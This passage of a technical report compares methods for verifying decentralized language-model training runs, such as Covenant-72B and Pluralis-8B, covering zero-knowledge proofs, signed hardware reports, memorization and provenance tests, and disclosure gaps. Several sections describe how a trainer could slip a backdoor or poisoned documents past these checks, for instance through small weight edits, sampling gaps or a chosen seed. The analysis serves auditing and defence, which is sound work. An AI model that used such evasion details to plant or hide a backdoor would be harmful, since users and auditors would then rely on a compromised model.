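Both sides then give (63, 143). If the trainer had written 23 instead of 22, the right side would be (65, 143). For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the test takes about 800 million multiplications, while computing the product takes 4.4 trillion. Modern proof systems use related methods, but the verifier needs only short commitments to the matrices.

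The test relies on exact arithmetic, because rounding can make *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ slightly even if *C* is the unaltered output of a graphics chip. Proof systems therefore usually convert a model's numbers to scaled integers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performs.

Functions that aren't made of additions and multiplications need extra work. One is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the trainer supplies the absolute value *a* of each number *z* and a bit *s* that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The proof shows that *z* = *a*(2*s* − 1) and that the output is *as*. If *z* is −3, then *a* is 3, *s* is 0 and the output is 0. The same bit determines whether the gradient passes through ReLU during the backward pass.

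### Chaining the proofs

A proof of one training step leaves the rest of the run unchecked. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solves this with recursion. The proof for step 500, for example, shows that step 500 was correct and that a valid proof exists for steps 1 to 499. The verifier therefore checks only the last proof, which is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run was.

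In a decentralized run, each contributor could prove its own round. The proof would link the hashes of the shared weights and the contributor's private state (its averages and error-feedback buffer) to the hashes of its update and new private state. The 873 gigabytes of state that make a Covenant-72B contribution so hard to replay would never have to leave the contributor's machines.

Producing the proofs is the obstacle. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an early protocol by Garg and colleagues (2023) was largely limited to demonstration-sized models such as logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. A later system by Sun and colleagues took less than a second to prove each update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights, trained on batches of 64 small images. The system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 15 minutes per update for a different network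 of about the same size, with batches of 16. The two times are not directly comparable, partly because the second system also has to link each proof to the one before.

At 15 minutes per step, proving Covenant-72B's 3.1 million local steps would take 88 years, or about five years if 17 contributors shared the work. The 15-minute figure is for a network with one seven-thousandth as many weights. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

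Their own system proves only what loss a finished checkpoint achieves on texts that an auditor chooses. The trainer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Anyone can measure the loss of a downloadable model directly, so this is mainly useful for models whose weights stay secret, such as those that Long and colleagues want to train. The proof does not show how the model was trained or rule out a backdoor.

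### A design for very large models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that proofs could become affordable if the trainer proves only randomly chosen parts of the run. Their design assumes one trainer in one data center:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. It then proves one training step on a batch that the auditor selects at random.
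2. During training, the graphics chips hash six intermediate results per layer in every step, and the trainer publishes these hashes as a chain. Devices under the auditor's control hash the traffic between machines, so that the trainer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. Later, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The trainer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that these entries match the published hashes and follow from the declared arithmetic.

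The trainer does the replay, and the auditor checks a proof of about 200 kilobytes. The proof covers the chip's actual floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checks them with integer equations called constraints. One multiplication and one addition together need about 90 constraints.

Most of the figures are estimates. The table is based on a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million, except where noted.

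| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for optimized software |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimated |
| All proofs during the run | About $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Estimated |
| Time until a working proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

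As in Liu and Sharma's system, repeating steps on the same type of chip keeps the slowdown far below Open-1B's. The estimated GPU time for the proofs assumes a speed of one million constraints per second per GPU, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. They also say nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They plan to try this first on a model with a million weights, and would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible.

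### What sampled proofs can miss

To limit the computation that proofs require, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries in each large matrix product. If 1% of the entries were changed, the probability of missing all of them would be only $10^{-20}$. But if a trainer altered one entry in a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the sample would have about a 1 in 58,000 chance of including it.

Direct edits to the weights may be even harder to catch. At the paper's rates, AdamW's square root and division need about 400 constraints per weight. Checking them for all 405 billion weights would take about 160 trillion, six times the estimate for the entire step. The estimate can therefore cover only a sample of the weight updates, even though a backdoor could enter through them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the hashes and the network record to help against small changes, but they do not analyze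 this formally.

The design could also reject an honest run because chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. The paper's figures put the rate at about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so Covenant-72B's roughly 279,000 GPU-hours would contain about 3 to 28. Auditors would need a rule for handling isolated mismatches, since a cheater could pass off a deliberate change as one of these errors. Step replay has the same problem.

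Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list training at several sites as an unsolved problem, because different parties then control the network links. Covenant-72B's public storage buckets could partly replace the auditor's devices, since other participants can see every update. But most of the traffic runs between the eight chips inside each contributor's machine, and neither the buckets nor the devices record it.

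Even proving the merging alone in full would take more than ten times as many GPU-hours as the training. Covenant-72B's merged updates contain about 120 trillion nonzero values. Proving that each one was added correctly would take about 3 million GPU-hours, at 90 constraints per value and the assumed proving speed. Log replay checks the same additions in days on a few ordinary servers.

Proofs that tolerate rounding might eventually require less computation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof in which both the prover and the verifier may round their calculations. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose result is within a small distance $\Delta_0$ of the exact answer, and almost always rejects a result that is further away than a larger distance $\Delta$. It may accept or reject results between those distances.

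This result is theoretical and comes without timings. It also brings back the problem with tolerances, because a trainer could hide an edit smaller than $\Delta$ in every step. The guarantee also requires extra digits of precision, and their number grows roughly in proportion to the number of consecutive operations.

### Chips that sign what they compute

Secure hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature. During production, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key. When a program starts in the chip's protected area, called a trusted execution environment, the chip computes the program's hash, which other software can't alter. The chip then signs a report containing this hash, a random number from the verifier to show the report is fresh, and any values the program adds.

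For a contributor to a decentralized run, the report could contain:

- the hash of the training code
- the hashes of the shared weights and the assigned text
- the hashes of the averages and the buffer before and after the round
- the hash of the update

A verifier checks the report's signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hash of the code that ran with the hash of the published code. Each report must also start from the private state that the contributor's previous report ended with. Nobody repeats the training, so different types of chip don't have to produce bit-identical results. Contributors could still rewrite their code, provided they published every version they used.

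*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses testing AI models with confidential computing, which NVIDIA offers on its graphics chips. Two countries that distrust each other could allow only jointly approved test code to run, without either seeing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

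### Who holds the machine

The verifier has to trust the chip's design, its built-in software and its manufacturer, which could certify a key that belongs to no real chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make such hardware, and estimate that chips built specially for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about adding a secure processor to existing chips, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. They think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years.

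Physical access is a particular problem in decentralized training because contributors own their machines. A data center tenant normally can't open the server, but a contributor can open their own machine, attach instruments to it and take as long as necessary. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's key could fake its location. A contributor could also use the key to sign a false training report, and the signature would look valid.

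One compromised chip could be enough to corrupt the training run, since a single contributor can submit poisoned updates. Renting machines from an independent cloud company would make physical attacks harder, but outsiders would then have to trust that company.

Signed reports could also show how many different machines took part, because each chip has its own key. This would make posing as twenty contributors more expensive, but an organizer could still buy twenty machines.

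A contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight chips, which constantly exchange data. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, NVIDIA's current technology lacks both the interface and the speed to hash all this traffic continuously. If all the chips ran inside one protected environment, the reports could still cover data entering and leaving the machine. 0G Labs has promised hardware-backed verification for decentralized training. To assess such a system, outsiders would need the signed reports and the code whose hashes those reports contain.

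### Traces of recently read text

Statistical tests need neither special chips nor help from the trainer beyond checkpoints and data. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, based one on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorization as

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen text}-\text{loss on } d$$

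Suppose the loss on unseen text is 3.00, and the loss on a document falls from 2.98 at one checkpoint to 2.85 at the next. The document's memorization score has risen from 0.02 to 0.15, which suggests that the model was trained on it between the two checkpoints. One document is weak evidence, so the test averages over many.

The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Memorization of each stretch of text was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then faded. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly documented models, and it was clearer in the larger models. Testing 1% of the text would take about 1.3% as much compute as the training, or around 3,600 GPU-hours for Covenant-72B.

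This test can expose checkpoints that an organizer fabricated by mixing two sets of weights. Choi and colleagues trained a model normally up to the fifth checkpoint, then filled in the rest of the series with mixtures of that checkpoint and a final one. The mixtures lacked the usual signs of memorization of the text they had supposedly just been trained on. In another experiment, the researchers joined the first part of one run to the second part of another. The later checkpoints showed no memorization of the text from before the join.

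The test can also estimate how much of the declared text the trainer skipped. The checker finds the memorization increase that 10% of unseen documents fall below. If 3% of the declared documents also fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 30% of them (3% divided by 10%). With a 1% sample, Choi and colleagues could distinguish an honest stretch of training from ones where they had left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the text.

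### Added text is much harder to find

The verifier can't test for memorization of a document it doesn't have, so Choi and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved between checkpoints. The distance was suspiciously large when they added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5% more text from GitHub.

Even the 5% came to about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used with their largest models. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions of data, inserted backdoors and small direct edits to the weights. It also works less well near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and that is a good time to insert a backdoor.

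The scheme derives the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. This stops a trainer from designing the data around a known order, because changing one document reshuffles all of them. But the trainer may choose a 32-bit number that is also used to compute the seed, so it could privately try up to 4.3 billion orders unless that number came from a source outside its control.

### Traces of the training order

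Memorization fades gradually, so a finished model still predicts late training text slightly better than early text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a model descends from a particular run. The test takes a random sample of the run's training text, measures the probability the model assigns to each piece, and correlates those probabilities with the order in which the run used the pieces.

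If chance decided the order, a model that has nothing to do with the run should show no correlation. A correlation $\rho$ over *n* pieces of text gives

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

from which a standard formula gives the p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance. With $\rho$ = 0.02 and *n* = 100,000, *t* is 6.3 and the p-value is about one in 8 billion. A barely visible trend is therefore enough if the sample is large.

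The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. When they tested a Pythia model against the training order of a separately trained model of the same size, the correlation was close to zero.

For Covenant-72B, the test would order the texts by the round in which each was used. It would be most useful for the chat version, which has no public training record connecting it to the base model. It could also expose an organizer who published an unrelated private model, even one trained on the same public dataset, because that model would have seen the texts in a different order.

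Kuditipudi and colleagues developed variants that need only text generated by the suspected model. A few hundred tokens were enough if they also repeated the last part of the original training run, for example the last 1%, with its text reshuffled. Without this retraining, they needed several hundred thousand.

### Traces of the starting weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares two models' weights to test whether the models share an origin. Each layer of a language model contains numbered units, and swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the model computes. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 of the other than any other unit in the same layer. If the units that most resemble each other across the two models tend to have the same number, the models probably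 share an origin.

The researchers compared 21 models with the same design, which made 210 pairs. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model fine-tuned on a further 750 billion tokens. The chance of a false alarm is known exactly, but the test fails if someone renumbers a model's units.

A more robust version first matches the units by how they respond to inputs. It distinguished related from unrelated models even after the team had retrained whole layers from scratch. It gives no exact error rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models behaved like ordinary p-values.

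An outsider could test whether a released model is related to any checkpoint from the public run, such as the one Covenant AI published after 420 billion tokens. If the test found no relationship, that would be strong evidence against the organizer's claim. A positive result proves less, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as related even if they only started from the same weights. An organizer could train a model privately from the public run's starting weights and still pass.

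The order test has a similar weakness, since an organizer could train a private model on the declared text in the declared order. Both tests also stay positive after fine-tuning, so they can't show that the model is unchanged. When the original weights are available, comparing hashes takes less compute and is much more precise.

### Cost, trust and small changes

The table compares the evidence each method gives about a run's released weights. "Small change" means a few hundred added documents or an undeclared edit to a few weights.

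| Method | Claim it can support | Cost | What outsiders must trust | Small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step | Origin of updates and correct merging | Impractical for large language models | The proof system | Detected |
| Sampled proofs | The same, within the sample | A few percent of training, by estimate | The proof system and the network devices | Easily missed |
| Signed hardware reports | Origin of updates, and number of machines | Suitable chips for every contributor | The manufacturer, and that nobody extracted a key | Detected if the keys are safe |
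| Memorization test | Use of the declared text | About 1.3% of training | That the checkpoints belong to the run | Missed |
| Training-order test | Descent from the declared run | Running the model on sampled text | That chance decided the order | Missed |
| Test of two models' weights | Shared starting weights | Comparing two files | That the comparison checkpoint is genuine | Missed |

None of these methods exposes poisoned documents in the declared data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for a trainer to prove that a public classifier flags at most a certain share of the training text. This check also relies on samples, so it could easily miss 250 documents among billions.

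For a run without proofs or secure chips, the memorization test is probably most useful for deciding which parts of training to replay. Choi and colleagues recommend retraining any stretch of training that looks suspicious. Auditors should still choose most of their replays at random, because a carefully planted backdoor would not make its stretch look suspicious.

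## What outsiders can check in the runs carried out so far

Most ways of verifying a training run need records, such as checkpoints, update files or an exact list of the training text, and outsiders can use only what somebody has published. How much organizers publish varies widely across five runs: INTELLECT-1, Psyche's Consilience, Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B and DiLoCoX-107B.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights, between 14 May and 23 June 2026 with outside contributors, most of whom supplied consumer graphics cards. 0G Labs (2026) cites DiLoCoX-107B when it disputes the claim that Covenant-72B is the largest run of its kind.

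### What each organizer has disclosed

In the table, "not found" means the organizer's report or announcements mention no public copy. "Not checked" means the answer would be in a repository, model page or technical paper that this comparison did not cover.

| Record | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | DiLoCoX-107B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Public | Checkpoint from the first run public | Public | Not found | Not found, promised for a retraining |
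| Intermediate checkpoints | Not checked | Not checked | Some public | Not found | Not found, promised for a retraining |
| Exact data and order | Not checked | Datasets named, order not checked | Main dataset named, final blend described by type, order not checked | Dataset named, order not found | Not found in announcements |
| Code version | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Repository public, version used not checked | Not checked |
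| Update log | Not checked | Not checked | Updates in contributors' own storage, present state not checked | Not found | Not found in announcements |
| Hashes made during the run | Not checked | Exchanged among participants, archive not checked | Not found | Not found | Not found in announcements |
| Contributor list | Not checked | Not checked | Registration numbers on the blockchain | Totals public, full list not found | Not found in announcements |

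A missing record is not evidence of misconduct. These organizers mainly wanted to show that training over the internet works, and storing hundreds of terabytes of old updates would not have improved their models.

Outsiders can download the model files for INTELLECT-1 and Consilience from Hugging Face, as Lidin and colleagues did to test them alongside Covenant-72B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, while Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Their paper lists the versions of the test software, so anyone can repeat the tests and notice if someone has since replaced a file with a very different model, although a backdoor could leave the scores unchanged.

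INTELLECT-1 may be harder to rebuild from individual updates than Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1's contributors exchanged results using an all-reduce, in which machines combine their numbers along the way and each ends up with the total. This leaves no separate update files unless somebody saves them. Covenant-72B's contributors had to upload separate files so that the others could download them.

### Covenant-72B's last 90 rounds

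Covenant-72B gives outsiders the most material to check. Lidin and colleagues say they have released the intermediate and final checkpoints and the fine-tuned model under the Apache license, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them.

To confirm that the published file is the run's last checkpoint, an outsider still needs a former contributor who kept the final weights and is willing to compare them. Without one, the outsider can only run a weaker test, which checks whether the file shares an origin with one of the earlier public checkpoints.

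The end of the run is the best place to start checking the merging. Lidin and colleagues compare the model at round 6,100, just before the switch to the final data blend, with the model at round 6,190. The updates merged in those 90 rounds come to about 3 terabytes, which takes 13 or 14 hours to download at 500 megabits per second. Merging them would take minutes, plus the time to unpack the files.

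An outsider could do this if the round 6,100 checkpoint was released, the contributors' storage still contains the updates, and the exact merging code is available. The checkpoint would also have to be in 32-bit form. Starting from a 16-bit (bfloat16) copy could shift a weight by up to about 0.4%, so the result would match only approximately and a small edit could go unnoticed.

These rounds deserve the attention because they noticeably changed the model. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, while four of the other six test scores fell slightly. The paper breaks down the data blend only by type, such as 27% instructions and 15% code, so an outsider can't tell which documents caused the rise. Replaying the logs would not show this either.

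An easier check needs no update files. Each contributor sends at most 64 values per chunk of 4,096 weights, and the merge includes at most 20 contributors. In one round, at most 20 × 64 = 1,280 weights in a chunk can therefore change, and the rest must stay exactly the same. If the organizer published the weights from rounds 6,189 and 6,190, anyone could count the changed weights in each chunk. This works even with 16-bit files, because identical numbers remain identical after rounding.

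A hidden fine-tuning step between the two checkpoints would typically change far more weights than that and be easy to detect. An attacker who edits only a few weights, or only weights that the updates also changed, would go undetected. The check doesn't work on published checkpoints that are many rounds apart, because the updates between them may together have changed nearly every weight.

Outsiders cannot check how contributors computed their updates. The optimizer averages and error-feedback buffers are missing, and the rules changed during the run. Covenant AI says in its progress report that it typically noticed when contributors had sped up their code, and then shortened the time allowed for processing. It also revised the reward mechanism to reduce late or out-of-sync submissions. To reconstruct the validator's choices, an outsider would need every version of its software and the round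 in which each took effect.

Outsiders can partly check who did the work, because anyone with the blockchain's full history can repeat the count of at least 70 registrations.

### The fine-tuning gap

The record of Covenant-72B's open run ends before the offline fine-tuning on about 14.8 billion tokens that produced the chat version.

Lidin and colleagues describe two stages in this step. The first took 36,500 training steps with 256 examples each, and the second took another 20,500 steps on longer examples, with 20% ordinary web text mixed in to preserve what the model had already learned. The examples came from open collections of conversations and instructions, and from material on code, mathematics, science and tasks for AI agents. The paper doesn't list the individual files.

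Even with a list of files, a checker would need the order of the examples to know which ones the model saw, because the first stage covered only about 68% of its dataset.

If both stages used the same batch size, the model processed about 14.6 million examples, of which a hypothetical 250 poisoned ones would make up one in 58,000. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so the small size of this stage isn't a good reason to ignore it.

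This gap would be much easier to close than the gaps in the open run. One team did all the work, so strangers hold none of the training state, and the stage used only about 1.3% as many tokens as pretraining. At the same speed per token, repeating it would take around 3,400 GPU-hours. Even with the 6.8-fold slowdown measured for Open-1B on one node, it would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the original pretraining took.

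To let outsiders replay the fine-tuning, Covenant AI would have to publish the examples in order, the code and settings, and the hash of the base checkpoint. It could also save the full training state every 1,000 steps, so that volunteers could each replay a part. At 32 bits per number, 57 such states would fill about 50 terabytes. Repeating the original fine-tuning exactly would require the same hardware and software, unless Covenant AI used reproducible arithmetic.

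This report does not establish whether INTELLECT-1's organizer fine-tuned the instruct version outside the network. If it did, the shared run's records would not cover that model either, and outsiders would need a separate record.

### Pluralis-8B's records stay with the organizer

Pluralis-8B was trained with pipeline parallelism. Pluralis split the model into seven stages and ran the first and last entirely on its own machines. After 5,000 steps, it opened the five middle stages to contributors, up to 60 at a time, and kept four machines of its own at each of them.

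Pluralis had all the parts needed to assemble the model, because it had machines at all seven stages and regularly saved checkpoints. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which is true of a contributor who holds one stage but not of Pluralis. Their paper also says that the run "was not decentralized" and depended on particular Pluralis machines.

An early reading of the run's public dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, attributed 92% of the computing power to Pluralis and 8% to contributors. The contributors' share later grew. Mid-run figures put the total at 39,749 trillion operations per second, with each of Pluralis' machines at the first and last stages supplying about 504 trillion. If its 20 machines at the middle stages were equally fast, Pluralis provided about 56% of the total and contributors about 44%.

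No one could replay this run from a log of updates, because the contributors did not send any. Each machine computed gradients on the text it received and applied them to its own copy of its stage. Every 20 steps, the machines at a stage averaged 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages. A record of these exchanges would show some of each machine's weights at intervals, but not the updates that produced them.

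The copies of a stage also never became identical. Training continued while an averaging round was in progress, and each machine then applied the average as a correction to its newer weights. Suppose machines A and B both hold a weight that starts at 0.500:

| Moment | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging begins | 0.5030 | 0.5010 |
| Average of the two | 0.5020 | 0.5020 |
| Correction | −0.0010 | +0.0010 |
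| Weight when the correction arrives | 0.5040 | 0.5015 |
| Weight after the correction | 0.5030 | 0.5025 |

Two honest contributors would therefore publish different hashes. If Pluralis released the model, it would have to state whether the file contained one machine's copy of each stage or an average of several copies. Contributors could then check only that their own copies matched the released weights to within a tolerance.

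Repeating the training would require more information. Pluralis used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and divided it into 10,080 shuffled parts. Programs called trainers read these parts and sent each piece of text to a machine chosen largely by how fast it had been working. A random seed can't reproduce these choices, because they depended on the speed of the machines and their internet connections at the time. A checker would need a record of where each piece of text was sent and of every averaging message that failed to arrive.

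Even the amount of training text is uncertain. The paper gives 500 billion tokens, which fits the roughly 503 billion in its 60,000 steps of 2,048 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion. Machines that had just joined processed some text that did not count toward the step total, but by the paper's figures this put the stages out of sync by only 0.9%. The two totals may be counts of different things, and a published list of the processed text would explain the difference.

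Pluralis also holds the records of who took part. A service called the Authorizer admitted each machine and stored its account, role and stage in a database. The network's shared directory listed only active machines, so a monitoring program run by Pluralis regularly saved copies of it. According to Avraham and colleagues, the operator can reconstruct who was present over time only from these copies.

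The public can see totals drawn from these records. Contributors supplied 330 machines, and Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. Like Covenant-72B's registrations, these figures don't show how many people took part.

The Authorizer could also check that a new machine was running an unmodified copy of the software. Unlike in Covenant-72B, contributors were not supposed to improve the code. Without signed hardware reports, such a check relies on software on a machine the contributor controls, so it is better at stopping careless changes than determined attackers. In May 2026, Pluralis Research's *Overview* still listed defenses against contributors who join to disrupt training as future work.

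No released weights have turned up, so outsiders have no file to test against any of the five claims in a release announcement. They can read the code, search the public dataset for suspicious text and look at the loss curve. Avraham and colleagues found that the curve was close to that of a conventional 27,000-step run using the same compression. This is good evidence that the training method works, but it comes from the organizer and is of little use for detecting hidden behavior.

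For Pluralis-13B, a test run with 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026, Pluralis replaced the central trainers with direct routing between participants. This takes one task away from the organizer, but it may make it harder to collect a complete record of the routes.

### What 0G Labs has shown about DiLoCoX-107B

0G Labs announced in March 2026 that it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile and ordinary connections of 1 gigabit per second. In an earlier press release, carried in The Defiant's *0G Labs Achieves Breakthrough in Decentralized AI Training With 100 Billion+ Parameters*, the company also said it had pretrained such a model in the experiments described in its research paper. Its chief executive called the method a proof of concept in the same release.

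The number of weights in a model does not show how much it was trained. A team can train a model with 107 billion weights on a trillion tokens, or only long enough to measure the speed and see the loss fall.

The computation used in training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. To match the computation of Covenant-72B, which was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, DiLoCoX-107B would have needed about 750 billion. If it had processed 10 billion, it would have used a little over 1% of Covenant-72B's computation. Both token counts for DiLoCoX-107B are hypothetical, because the March announcement doesn't give one. The announcement also omits how many machines took part and who owned them, so a reader can't tell whether the run was decentralized in the sense of having many independent contributors.

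The announcement describes the research as peer-reviewed but mentions only its appearance on a preprint server, which publishes papers without peer review. A journal or conference may have reviewed it separately. Even then, reviewers would normally judge the paper's methods and reported results without repeating a training run of this size.

0G Labs also said in March that it had begun retraining the model in public. It promised to release all weights, checkpoints and benchmark results when training finishes, to document the data and progress throughout, and to support the result with secure hardware. In a separate post, 0G promises transparency about "data, weights, and convergence history".

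None of the headlines in 0G's *The ØG Newsroom* up to 17 August 2026 reports a completed retraining, and none after March mentions DiLoCoX by name. The work may be continuing, or the company may have reported on it elsewhere. In May it released a different model, with 35 billion weights. 0G Labs' *0G's first proprietary AI model is live* (2026) calls this model the first that the company "trained, deployed, and serves through its own stack". That description doesn't contradict the claim about 2025, since the company may never have offered DiLoCoX-107B to users.

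Outsiders can't currently check any of the five claims for DiLoCoX-107B. Even a perfectly documented retraining would show only that 0G Labs can train such a model now. To support the claim about July 2025, the company would have to release records from that time, such as the original weights, several checkpoints and the training text in the order it was used. Outsiders could then run a memorization test to see whether the checkpoints fit the declared training. If the company published hashes of these files in 2025, they would also show that the files weren't made later.

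### Who keeps the records after a split

Covenant AI, which organized the run, left the Bittensor network in April 2026. This makes its model harder to verify later, because Covenant AI and Bittensor each control only part of the record.

| Record | Who controls it | How outsiders could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration numbers and storage locations | The computers that maintain Bittensor's blockchain | Nobody keeps the chain's full history |
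| Update files | Each contributor, in rented cloud storage | The contributor deletes them or stops paying |
| Checkpoints made during the run | The leading validator | The validator keeps only recent ones |
| Tokenized training text | Whoever runs the storage it was served from | The operator closes the storage |
| Released weights | Covenant AI's account on Hugging Face | The account holder removes or replaces them |

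Covenant AI has described the run's storage system as providing transparent, time-stamped records of contributions. But the blockchain holds only the storage locations and the keys for reading them, so once a contributor empties its storage, its blockchain entry no longer leads to any data.

Keeping the files also costs money. At one cent per gigabyte per month, someone whose updates were merged in every round would pay about $120 a month to store 12.3 terabytes of files. Because the run was over, the files would no longer earn anything even if the organizer and the network had stayed on good terms.

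Sam Dare has accused Bittensor's co-founder of holding too much power. The accusation is unconfirmed and does not concern the training records, but it matters for verification because the blockchain is useful as independent evidence only if no single party can rewrite its history. Copies of that history held by people on neither side of the dispute would protect outsiders whether or not the accusation is true.

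One advantage of dividing the records this way is that neither Covenant AI nor Bittensor can easily rewrite all of them. For Pluralis-8B, one company holds the checkpoints, membership history and measurements. This makes them easier to preserve, but outsiders would have to trust that company not to change them.

Outsiders can still prevent some of the damage. Anyone can download Covenant-72B's released files, compute their hashes and enter them in a dated public log, which would expose any later replacement. Former contributors who still have the weights from round 6,190 could also publish hashes, after converting their copies the same way the released files were converted. Someone could also copy the remaining update files, starting with the 3 terabytes from the last 90 rounds.
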